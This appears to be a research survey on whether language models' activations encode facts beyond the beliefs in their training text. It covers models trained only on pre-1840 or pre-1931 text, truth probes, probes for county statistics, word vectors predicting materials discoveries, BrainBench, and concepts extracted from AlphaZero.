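English library books come with a year of publication, but most digital collections of old Chinese texts do not. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) meant to train his first model only on text up to 1840, and he dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it predicted the next one, which came into use after 1840.

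Liu then re-dated the collection book by book and trained a new model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books. To test it, he used a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history describes events from before and after 1840 in much the same official style, so vocabulary is less of a problem than with the English event tests. Some periods may still be harder to predict than others, so he divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B:

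r = surprise of the old-text model / surprise of the modern model.

The value of r was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 (1.33) than for events up to 1820 (0.96). The same comparison between modern models showed almost no rise.

Liu also trained smaller models that differed only in their training text. To one model's text, he added later court records and some later books, which increased it by 2.7 percent. The rise in surprise shrank from 33 to 16 percent. The two models performed almost identically on events before the 1820s and diverged from the decade in which the added records begin. This is stronger evidence than the English curves, because Liu changed the text himself and the surprise changed with it.

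The results also show that a model's knowledge can run out well before its cutoff. Surprise was already rising for the 1820s, because the court chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 was not compiled until 1856. The model could usually pick the right courtesy name (a name given to educated men in adulthood) for people who died before 1800, but it did much worse for people born between 1760 and 1800, since biographies tend to appear late in a person's life or after it. A fair test of period beliefs should therefore use claims that specialists had settled some decades before the cutoff.

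Liu reports that some contamination remains in the corpus. One medical classic still contains 2,741 notes that its editor wrote in 1924, and at least four books seem to date from after 1840. None of his tests on the new model revealed this. Anyone using the model to study old medical beliefs would need to know about the notes, but would only find them by searching the corpus.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Perplexity averaged 31 for 92 real historical events, 75 for 92 invented events, and 133 for 92 prompts that gave real people invented deeds, such as an eleventh-century poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying.

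Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has encoded facts as well as patterns of grammar. The full sentences about real events hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them. But phrases from those sentences often did appear, while phrases such as "campaign against the Arab Empire" never did. The model may therefore have distinguished what the chronicles recorded from what they did not, rather than true from false. The researchers also did not date their corpus, so the model has no clear cutoff date.

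The study also found that the model's expressions of doubt did not show what it had learned. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, ministers often claim ignorance out of politeness before giving a confident answer, and the model reproduced this pattern. This is a good reason to examine the activations of vintage models instead of relying on their stated confidence.

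### The missing experiment with truth probes

No one seems to have published a study that applies truth probes to a vintage model. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen changed individual neurons in talkie and recorded its answers to the question "Who are you?", which included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and Rebellion personified. This shows that researchers can study talkie's internals, but it concerns personas rather than truth. The nearest work on truth is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which tested modern models playing historical figures.

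Researchers would fit a probe to talkie's activations on true and false statements that specialists judged correctly in 1930 and still do, using both plain and negated sentences. They would then apply the probe, unchanged, to claims that the specialists of 1930 got wrong, and repeat the procedure on the modern twin. The table shows the scores we would expect from a probe that tracks only truth and from one that follows the expert consensus in each model's text.

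| Claim | Specialists in 1930 | Truth probe, either model | Consensus probe, talkie | Consensus probe, modern twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water contains hydrogen. | Accepted | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The continents have moved. | Mostly rejected | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Human cells have 48 chromosomes. | Accepted | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The Sun goes round the Earth. | Rejected | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The twin lets researchers estimate both weights. Using the earlier coordinates, with t for truth and e for expert consensus, the chromosome claim has t = −1 in both models, but e = +1 in talkie and −1 in the twin. If the two probes have similar weights, the scores are

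talkie: −w_t + w_e; modern twin: −w_t − w_e.

The difference between them is 2w_e and their average is −w_t. Taking the difference also cancels any effect of the sentence's wording that both models share.

The aether would be a poor choice for talkie, because most physicists had given it up by 1930. It suits GPT-1900 better, and probably TypewriterLM, whose text mostly dates from when physicists took it for granted.

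Talkie's probe may well score the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes as true and the claim that continents move as false. The experiments with altered training text suggest this, because truth directions there matched the claims that documents agreed on, even when those claims were wrong. If so, a truth direction would reflect what specialists believed at the time of the training text, and a probe on a current model would not help find today's expert errors.

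Alfred Wegener had already published his case for continental drift, based on matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. If the probe scored the moving continents as true, the model could therefore have picked up on the evidence or on the writers who supported him. Later text could also have leaked into its training data. The chromosome claim helps tell these explanations apart because nothing in print by 1930 had settled the correct number. A probe that was right only about the continents could be responding to published evidence, but if it was also right about the chromosomes, leakage would be the most likely explanation.

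To find out whether the probe responds to good evidence or just to the existence of supporters, researchers would need to test it on disputed claims that turned out to be false, such as the claim that Mars had canals, which also had well-known defenders and many critics. If vindicated claims scored higher than refuted ones with similar support in the corpus, the model would contain information about who was right that was missing from the consensus of its period. Even a small difference would be interesting for microscope AI.

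Scores near zero for all the disputed claims would be harder to interpret, because they could reflect an even mixture of truth and consensus or a model that knows too little about the subject. Model size is a serious concern. Talkie scores 50 percent on a four-option test of everyday common sense, about the same as GPT-2 XL from 2019. Bao and colleagues found no truth direction in Llama-2-7B that held for negated statements. Before testing disputed claims, researchers should check that their probe works on period facts it was not fitted to, including negated ones.

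Researchers should also use the version of talkie without fine-tuning. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues started with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet may give higher scores to answers that sound right today. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM and allowed its training answers to contain only words from an old source passage, plus common function words.

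Comparing models with different cutoffs would also help test whether a probe tracks expert consensus or the facts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The neutron was discovered within that period, in 1932. A probe that tracks expert consensus should therefore give the claim that nuclei contain electrons a high score in models with cutoffs around 1930 and a lower score in the 1946 model, while a probe that tracks the facts should give it a low score in every model.

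### Working out relativity from the evidence

A vintage model might be able to derive a later discovery that is missing from its training text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this by training a model on everything up to 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most of the ideas and observations needed were already available. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the behaviour of falling objects and an anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

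*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a more controlled version, in which the system receives the earlier observations and some consistency requirements and has to come up with the principles. It cites a recent attempt, Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis*, in which Hla gave the observations behind quantum theory and relativity to GPT-1900, his 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900.

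Success on such a test is hard to interpret because modern knowledge can enter in several ways. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using answers freely written by modern language models, which could carry modern ideas or phrasing even if they never mention relativity. The choice of observations is also a hint, because physicists in 1900 faced many puzzling results and did not know which ones mattered. Einstein had to work out that the photoelectric effect was important, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal with an energy that depends on the light's colour and not its brightness. A model whose prompt singles out this effect is spared that step. A judge who knows the right answer, whether human or AI, may also read it into a vague sentence.

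GPT-1900 is also very weak. Before fine-tuning, it scores 24 percent on a set of hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25. If a model this weak writes a sentence that sounds like Einstein, a hint or luck is a more likely explanation than reasoning.

Changing the observations would be a good control. Researchers could tell the model that brighter light gives the electrons more energy and that colour makes no difference, as a simple wave theory would suggest. A model that reasons from the evidence should then stop proposing that light comes in packets. If it still does, the idea must have come from something other than the observations. Publishing every answer, including the wrong ones, would also help.

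Programming is a cleaner test because a computer can check the answers. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and then new problems, with 100 attempts at each. The models solved only a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus. This is a modest achievement, but the idea of undoing an operation had to come from talkie's training text, and the models have slowly improved at the task with scale.

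None of this shows whether a truth direction tracks the facts, because in these tests the decisive evidence comes from the prompt. Researchers could combine the two lines of work by measuring a truth probe's score for a claim such as "A moving clock runs slow" in a pre-1900 model, before and after giving the model the evidence for it. They would need to compare the change with the effect of irrelevant text of the same length, since Schouten and colleagues found that even random characters can change a probe's scores.

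## Recovering facts that no one wrote down

A fact can be missing from every document in a corpus and still follow from many of them together. Perhaps no document states the share of overdue mortgages in a small Texas county, but many describe its jobs, house prices and neighbouring counties. A model that produces such a fact cannot have copied it from a writer who already believed it.

Two other explanations remain. The researcher may have supplied the fact through the labels used to fit the probe. If the fact is a future scientific finding, the model may have predicted what scientists would do, which is a fact about people.

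### Economic statistics

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". It compared the number the model wrote next with an estimate from a linear probe on the activations at the last token. Because each sentence supplies 4,096 activations, the probe was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

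They tested nine statistics for 3,142 US counties, nine for 1,986 listed US firms, and others for regions of Britain, Germany and the European Union. Their main measure was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in the right order and 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the true one. For regions, they always tested the probe on states (or their equivalents) whose labels were not used to train it.

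| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County: population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County: unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| County: mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County: businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firm: total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firm: cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firm: price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The probe's advantage was largest for obscure statistics. Llama often wrote the exact population of a large county, but for most other statistics its answers clustered on a few values. The probe's estimates were spread out more realistically, though they were not exact either. Fifty labelled examples were enough for the probe to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently improve its answers. Qwen QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer,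 but a probe on the model it was built from still did better on most statistics.

Buckmann and colleagues also used the activations to fill in missing data. They deleted between 10 and 50 percent of the values of some statistics, then estimated them from the remaining statistics with standard methods. Adding a 25-number summary of Llama's activations for each county's name reduced the average absolute error for US counties by 14 percent. In another test, they fitted probes on data for whole states and applied them to counties. The probes were more accurate than the model's written answers for most statistics, but less accurate than guessing for population.

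### A stored figure or a new regression

A probe can estimate well how many mortgages are overdue in a county even if the model has never stored anything about them. Suppose the activations contain only a county's income and its distance from a large city. Fifty labelled counties are enough for a regression to learn that poorer and more remote counties have, say, more overdue mortgages. The probe then takes only income and distance from the model and gets their connection with mortgages from the labels.

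The results are mixed on whether the model computes something specific to the question. For regions, it seems to, because the probe did better when the prompt named the statistic than when it contained only the region's name. For firms, the two prompts did equally well on most statistics, as expected if the probe estimates them from general features of the firm. When probes were trained on all but one statistic, they usually predicted the remaining one less accurately than the written answers did, so the activations do not seem to have a common format for the requested number.

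One method needed no correct labels for the target statistic. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the other statistics and on Llama's own written answers for the target, so the connection with the target came from the model. The network's estimates beat those written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The gain may come from pooling Llama's answers, in which case any mistake that Llama made about every poor county would remain.

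Several controls could help separate a stored figure from a new regression:

- Leaving out whole states, as Buckmann and colleagues did, stops a probe from learning a state's average and repeating it. It does not stop the probe from learning a connection with income that holds in every state.
- Comparing the probe with a regression on known statistics shows whether the activations add anything. The missing-data test does this in part. However, its baseline had no information about location, and neighbouring counties tend to be alike, so Llama may have helped just by indicating where each county is.
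- Exceptions are more informative. Researchers could predict overdue mortgages from income, location and the other statistics, then check whether the probe predicts the remaining errors, such as a rich county where many people are behind on their payments.
- An invented statistic, such as rent multiplied by life expectancy, would show how accurate a probe can be when the model has no stored figure to read.

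All of these statistics were public, so any figure Llama had stored would be one that someone had already written down. Some of the tables may have been in Llama's training text. Buckmann and colleagues suggest repeating the work with private data.

The study also does not show that activations track facts instead of beliefs, because a probe is trained to estimate whatever its labels measure. People's beliefs about a county are evidence about the county. Even if the activations encoded only those beliefs, a regression trained on real figures would use them to estimate the figures fairly well, and it would correct any exaggeration that was the same for every county.

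### Maps and dates

The same question came up earlier about maps. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge regressions to the activations for the names of 39,585 places, 37,539 historical figures and four other sets of names and headlines. They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With Llama-2-70B, R² was 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died, and 0.36 for places within New York City.

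Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out the main weakness themselves. If the model has a separate feature for each country, a probe can compute

latitude = Σ (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0).

If the model encoded only that Paris and Marseille are in France, the probe would place both at about 47 degrees north, and it would have learned the map from its labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random, the error for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as weak evidence that the model represents space.

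Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested static word vectors as a control, which the earlier work had not done. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and no network processes the name in context. Barenholtz fitted the same regressions to the average vector of the words in each place's name, and to vectors computed separately for each place with a Wikipedia article.

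| Source | R², latitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the place itself | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 km |

Predicting a place's location from its country alone gives an R² of 0.96, so even a very high R² is weak evidence of a map. Similarly, predicting dates from the century alone gives an R² of almost 1. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average location of the missing continent. But after Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that country membership could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude, which suggests some finer detail.

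Word vectors can encode a map because people tend to mention nearby places together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves for simple word-vector models that maps and timelines emerge when how often two names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are. Words other than place names also help locate places. In Barenholtz's data, the vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for places further south were closer to the one for "dengue". Researchers recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics as early as 2009.

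Barenholtz's results weaken the claim that Llama builds a map of its own, but they support the idea that text contains facts its writers did not state. The statistics of ordinary writing contain a rough map, and a simple method can extract it. The writers should also distort this map, since they probably mention London and Sydney together more often than the distance would suggest. The Llama-2-7B probe is too imprecise to test for the human mistake about Reno and San Diego, because the two cities are only about 240 km apart from west to east and the probe is typically off by three times as much.

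### An unnamed city

If a model states a fact in words, the answer cannot have come from a probe's labels. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places identified only by numbers. One example gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact. The other four places were Tokyo, New York, Lagos and São Paulo.

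One distance puts the unknown place somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules out one of them. The researchers added random noise to the distances so that the model could not just match them with memorised figures. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown place. They gave the model about 5,000 examples for each place, enough for the noise to average out.

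The fine-tuned models then answered questions about which city City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. They had no examples in the prompt and did not write out any reasoning. The baseline was the probability of the same answer to similar questions about the other places, which controls for a general tendency to answer "Paris". GPT-3.5 consistently beat it. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the method essentially failed, so the fine-tuned model had probably inferred the location during training.

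Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, although no training example stated this. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but Treutlein and colleagues describe this ability as unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns.

This is good evidence that training can combine scattered documents into a conclusion that none of them contains. It does not show that models favour true conclusions over false ones, because the distances were correct apart from random noise. If the distances had all pointed to Madrid, the model would presumably have answered "Madrid", much as Llama accepted false claims made consistently across thousands of documents. The task was also easier than discovering something new, because the model had already learned the name of the place at those coordinates and a great deal about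 it, and few obscure facts have 5,000 sentences of evidence.

### Materials that nobody had reported

Scientific findings that appear after the training text ends are a stricter test, because nobody could have written them down. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen et al., 2019) looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. It computed static word vectors from about 1.5 million abstracts, ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", and then removed every compound that an abstract had already mentioned alongside that word or a related one.

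The remaining compounds scored highly because of indirect links. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ tended to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", words that also tend to appear near good thermoelectrics.

Tshitoyan and colleagues tested the method by repeating it with 18 cutoff years from 2001 to 2018, each time using only earlier abstracts. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times more likely to study one of the top 50 compounds as a thermoelectric than a random compound they had not yet studied. They were three times more likely to study one of the top 50 than a random compound with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. One of the top five compounds for 2009, CuGaTe₂, turned out to be among the best thermoelectrics known.

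In Berkeley Lab's account of the work, Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, said that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". But the historical test measured what people went on to study. A compound had to pass through several stages to count as a success:

P(reported) = P(tested) × P(works, if tested) × P(published, if it works).

Suppose that researchers test 2 percent of all compounds, that half of those work, and that they publish every success and no failures. One percent of all compounds are then reported. If a method picks compounds that researchers are eight times as likely to test, regardless of whether they work, 8 percent of its picks will be reported. If it instead picks only compounds that work, regardless of whether researchers are likely to test them, 2 percent will be reported. Scoring methods by how many of their picks are reported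 can therefore reward knowledge of scientists more than knowledge of materials.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also checked their predictions without relying on later publications. They used quantum physics to calculate each compound's power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance. The ten untested compounds they ranked highest averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all untested compounds and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is the study's best evidence that the vectors carried information about nature.

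The second check compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. The correlation for the power factor was 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the physics calculations. But researchers had already measured these materials, so the abstracts may have discussed the good ones more often.

### Predicting the scientists

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans tested directly how much of this success comes from predicting what researchers will do. They ignored nearly all of the papers' text and built a network that linked each paper only to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentioned. They then simulated random walks through the network. A walk might start at "ferroelectric", move to a paper that mentions the word, then to one of its authors, then to a material in another of that author's papers. Materials that the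 walks connected closely with a property ranked highly as predictions.

With a cutoff of 2001 and testing against discoveries up to 2018, its predictions for three kinds of energy material were about twice as precise as those from a replication of the word-vector method. It also predicted who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40 percent published such a discovery the next year.

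Only part of the gain came from knowing the authors. Walks between materials and properties alone also beat the word vectors, perhaps because most words in an abstract are irrelevant.

The COVID-19 results show most clearly that such tests measure how well a method predicts what researchers will try. Sourati and Evans made predictions with a 2020 cutoff and counted a therapy or vaccine as a success if it entered a clinical trial, whether or not it helped patients. Within a year, 36 to 38 percent of the network's suggestions had entered trials, compared with 10 percent of the text-based method's.

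Sourati and Evans then reversed the method, looking for materials that the word vectors linked to a property but that were far from the researchers who studied it. A setting from −1 to 1 controlled how strongly the method avoided those researchers. As it rose above zero, scientists reported far fewer of the predicted materials, or reported them much later. The predictions' scores, based on physical theory or, for diseases, on protein interaction data, did not collapse until the setting reached about 0.4. For many properties, the scores first rose above the average for published discoveries.

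So the word vectors seem to contain some information about which materials work, beyond which ones scientists will try. But the evidence comes from scientists' own theories and data, and few of these materials have been tested in a laboratory.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) uses experiments that scientists had already done, so the models don't have to predict what scientists will try. Its test, BrainBench, has 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

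Guessing would get 50 percent. The language models averaged 81.4 percent and 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent. The experts who rated their knowledge of a topic highest reached only 66.2 percent.

Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the results were new to the models, since a 2023 date doesn't guarantee that. The models did no better on abstracts from early in the year than on later ones, and a standard test for memorised passages found no sign of memorisation. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it also beat the experts.

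The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed between the two versions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models combine information from the background and methods. That may be right, but researchers write an abstract's opening after they know the result, and a team that found an increase may introduce its study in a way that leads up to one. The people who altered the abstracts tried to remove obvious clues, but a model could still detect a subtle mismatch between the opening and the altered result.

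*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds to this doubt. Models trained on reversed scientific text did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on ordinary text. High scores evidently do not require reading a study and predicting its result in anything like the way a scientist does.

BrainBench also treats whatever the journal printed as the right answer, even if the effect was a fluke. Models inherit the scientific record's bias towards positive results, as *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues. This bias could help them on BrainBench, because the journal selected its new papers in much the same way as its old ones. So although BrainBench tests prediction rather than recall, it can't show whether a model has learned how the brain works or what neuroscientists report about it.

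### Newer forecasting tests

Tests from 2026 differ in what they count as a correct prediction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for ideas that machine-learning researchers would soon pursue. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to pick which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of up to 16 earlier experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true.

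| Test | Date split | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Monthly cutoffs, July 2024 to June 2025 | GPT-4.1 with recent abstracts: 49% of attempts include an idea that a later paper matches | 76% when GPT-4.1 works from a summary of recent papers |
| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* | Benchmark entries from 2024 on; Llama 3.1's training text ends in December 2023 | GPT-5 and other leading models | Small trained models do about as well or better |
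| Sehwag and colleagues | Papers published after 31 March 2025 | Human experts: about 20% correct | 14% to 26% correct |
| Igoe and colleagues | None; the tested experiment is withheld | Always answering 50%: error score of 0.25 | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: no significant improvement |

Li and colleagues set out to predict researchers' ideas, so a high score is not evidence that a model has learned about nature. It may not even be good evidence that the model can predict researchers. The small model Qwen2.5-7B had a matching idea in 95 percent of its attempts, well ahead of GPT-4.1, but its ideas were also broader, which made them easier to match with one of several hundred new papers. Some of the models may also have seen those papers in training.

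Choosing between two research ideas is closer to a test of knowledge about the world, because running the code determines which one scores higher. But people still chose which ideas to try and which scores to publish.

In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, people other than the original authors described the experiments, so the wording is much less likely to hint at the result. Many questions also asked for a number or an explanation, so the scores are not comparable with BrainBench's. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the experts than for the models. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time either way. On BrainBench, however, models were more often right when the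 gap between the two perplexities was large. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the best available.

Igoe and colleagues come closest to testing knowledge of nature alone. Two of their three sources are large screens, which measure how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells and which genes those cells need to survive. The screens cover thousands of genes, whether or not anyone had a reason to suspect them, and a hypothesis counts as true if its measurement passes a fixed threshold. Scientists' choices of what to test and journals' choices of what to print therefore have little influence on the answers. Those choices have more influence on the third source, a catalogue of published links between genes and traits.

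Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their stated probabilities were so badly calibrated that answering 50 percent every time would have been about as accurate. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on such questions raised the AUROC to 0.82 and reduced the error score to 0.18. The evidence was in the prompt, so these figures mostly measure how well a model weighs results others have measured. When Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two of the three sources and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

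## What such models can yield for science

When a text-trained model scores a new claim as true, researchers have to find out whether the score reflects the world or people's beliefs about it. Models trained on games or laboratory measurements largely avoid this problem because people's beliefs play a much smaller part in their training. These models show what researchers can achieve by reading a model's internals when the problem is mostly absent. Further training on answers that a computer or an experiment has checked can reduce the problem in text-trained models.

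### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. They were looking for concepts that explain a plan. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one line of play. The researchers compared the activations along that line, z⁺, with the activations along lines it rejected, z⁻, and searched for a vector v with

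v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, while keeping v's entries small and mostly zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which favours concepts that the program learned late in training.

The next two checks removed most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether that version chose the same moves as the full program in new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new to people, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining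 candidates. This check serves the same purpose as divergent statements, because it discards whatever AlphaZero and human players have in common.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
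|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

The results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Given how many puzzles each player saw, the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. No grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the program's style or from easier puzzles in the last round. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, and random positions helped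 it much less.

Matching AlphaZero's move is also not quite the same as finding the best move, but the grandmasters could settle this by playing out the positions and seeing whether they won more often.

### Models trained on measurements

Sharkey and colleagues generalise the idea behind this work, arguing that an AI that outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people don't know. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. However, an AI can also outperform such tools by calculating more, in which case there may be no new concept to find.

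In 2023, a team led by James Collins at MIT trained networks on laboratory measurements of how about 39,000 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers worked out which parts of a molecule accounted for high predicted antibiotic activity. This led them to a new structural class of antibiotics, two of which worked in infected mice. The training labels were experimental results, so chemists' opinions about which molecules look like antibiotics could not directly determine the predictions.

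More recent work on cells shows that this is much harder when the measurements don't contain the answer. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in individual cells. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. It switched off one feature at a time and measured how later features responded. The two models shared 1,142 links between areas of biology, over ten times as many as expected by chance.

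Kendiukhov then compared the links with experiments in which biologists had silenced individual genes. The models got the direction of the effect right 56.4 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. He concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. For example, two genes that both respond to an infection will become more active together even if neither affects the other. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the same two models. Both models learned from public collections of cell data and may share gaps, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

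Human beliefs can also re-enter when researchers interpret a model's features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses language models to label features of Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. A language model that learned biology from papers may label an unfamiliar feature as the closest concept biologists have already named. The paper partly guards against this by turning each label into a prediction that could prove wrong. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) adds that single features often contain fragments or mixtures of biological concepts, and that a model that generalises poorly can yield a misleading interpretation even when the interpretation method is sound.

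People also decide what to measure and how. For example, pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, tend to read too high for people with dark skin. A model trained on those readings would learn the error along with the physiology. The choice of labels matters even more. A model trained on scans labelled with radiologists' verdicts does best by predicting those verdicts, while one trained on biopsy results does best by predicting the disease, at least among patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy.

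### Training on checked outcomes

Developers can give a text-trained model some of the same advantage by training it on checked outcomes. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by running the code or verifying the proof. Training then makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable.

The ulcer example shows how this differs from predicting text, which left the model answering "bacteria" 30 percent of the time. Now suppose a checker with access to biopsies gives each answer y a reward R(y), which is 1 for "bacteria" and 0 for "stress". The average reward is J = Σ p(y)R(y), or 0.3 at the start. In the standard method, an average training step changes the model's raw score for each answer in proportion to

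p(y) · (R(y) − J).

The push is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for "bacteria" and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 for "stress". The push towards "bacteria" continues until the model gives that answer almost every time.

The training text still matters, because it determines which answers the model tries. If the probability of "bacteria" were only 1 in 10,000, the push would be about 2,000 times weaker, and the model would need 10,000 attempts for a 63 percent chance of giving the right answer at least once. Checking can therefore promote an idea that is rare in the corpus, but only if the model sometimes writes it down.

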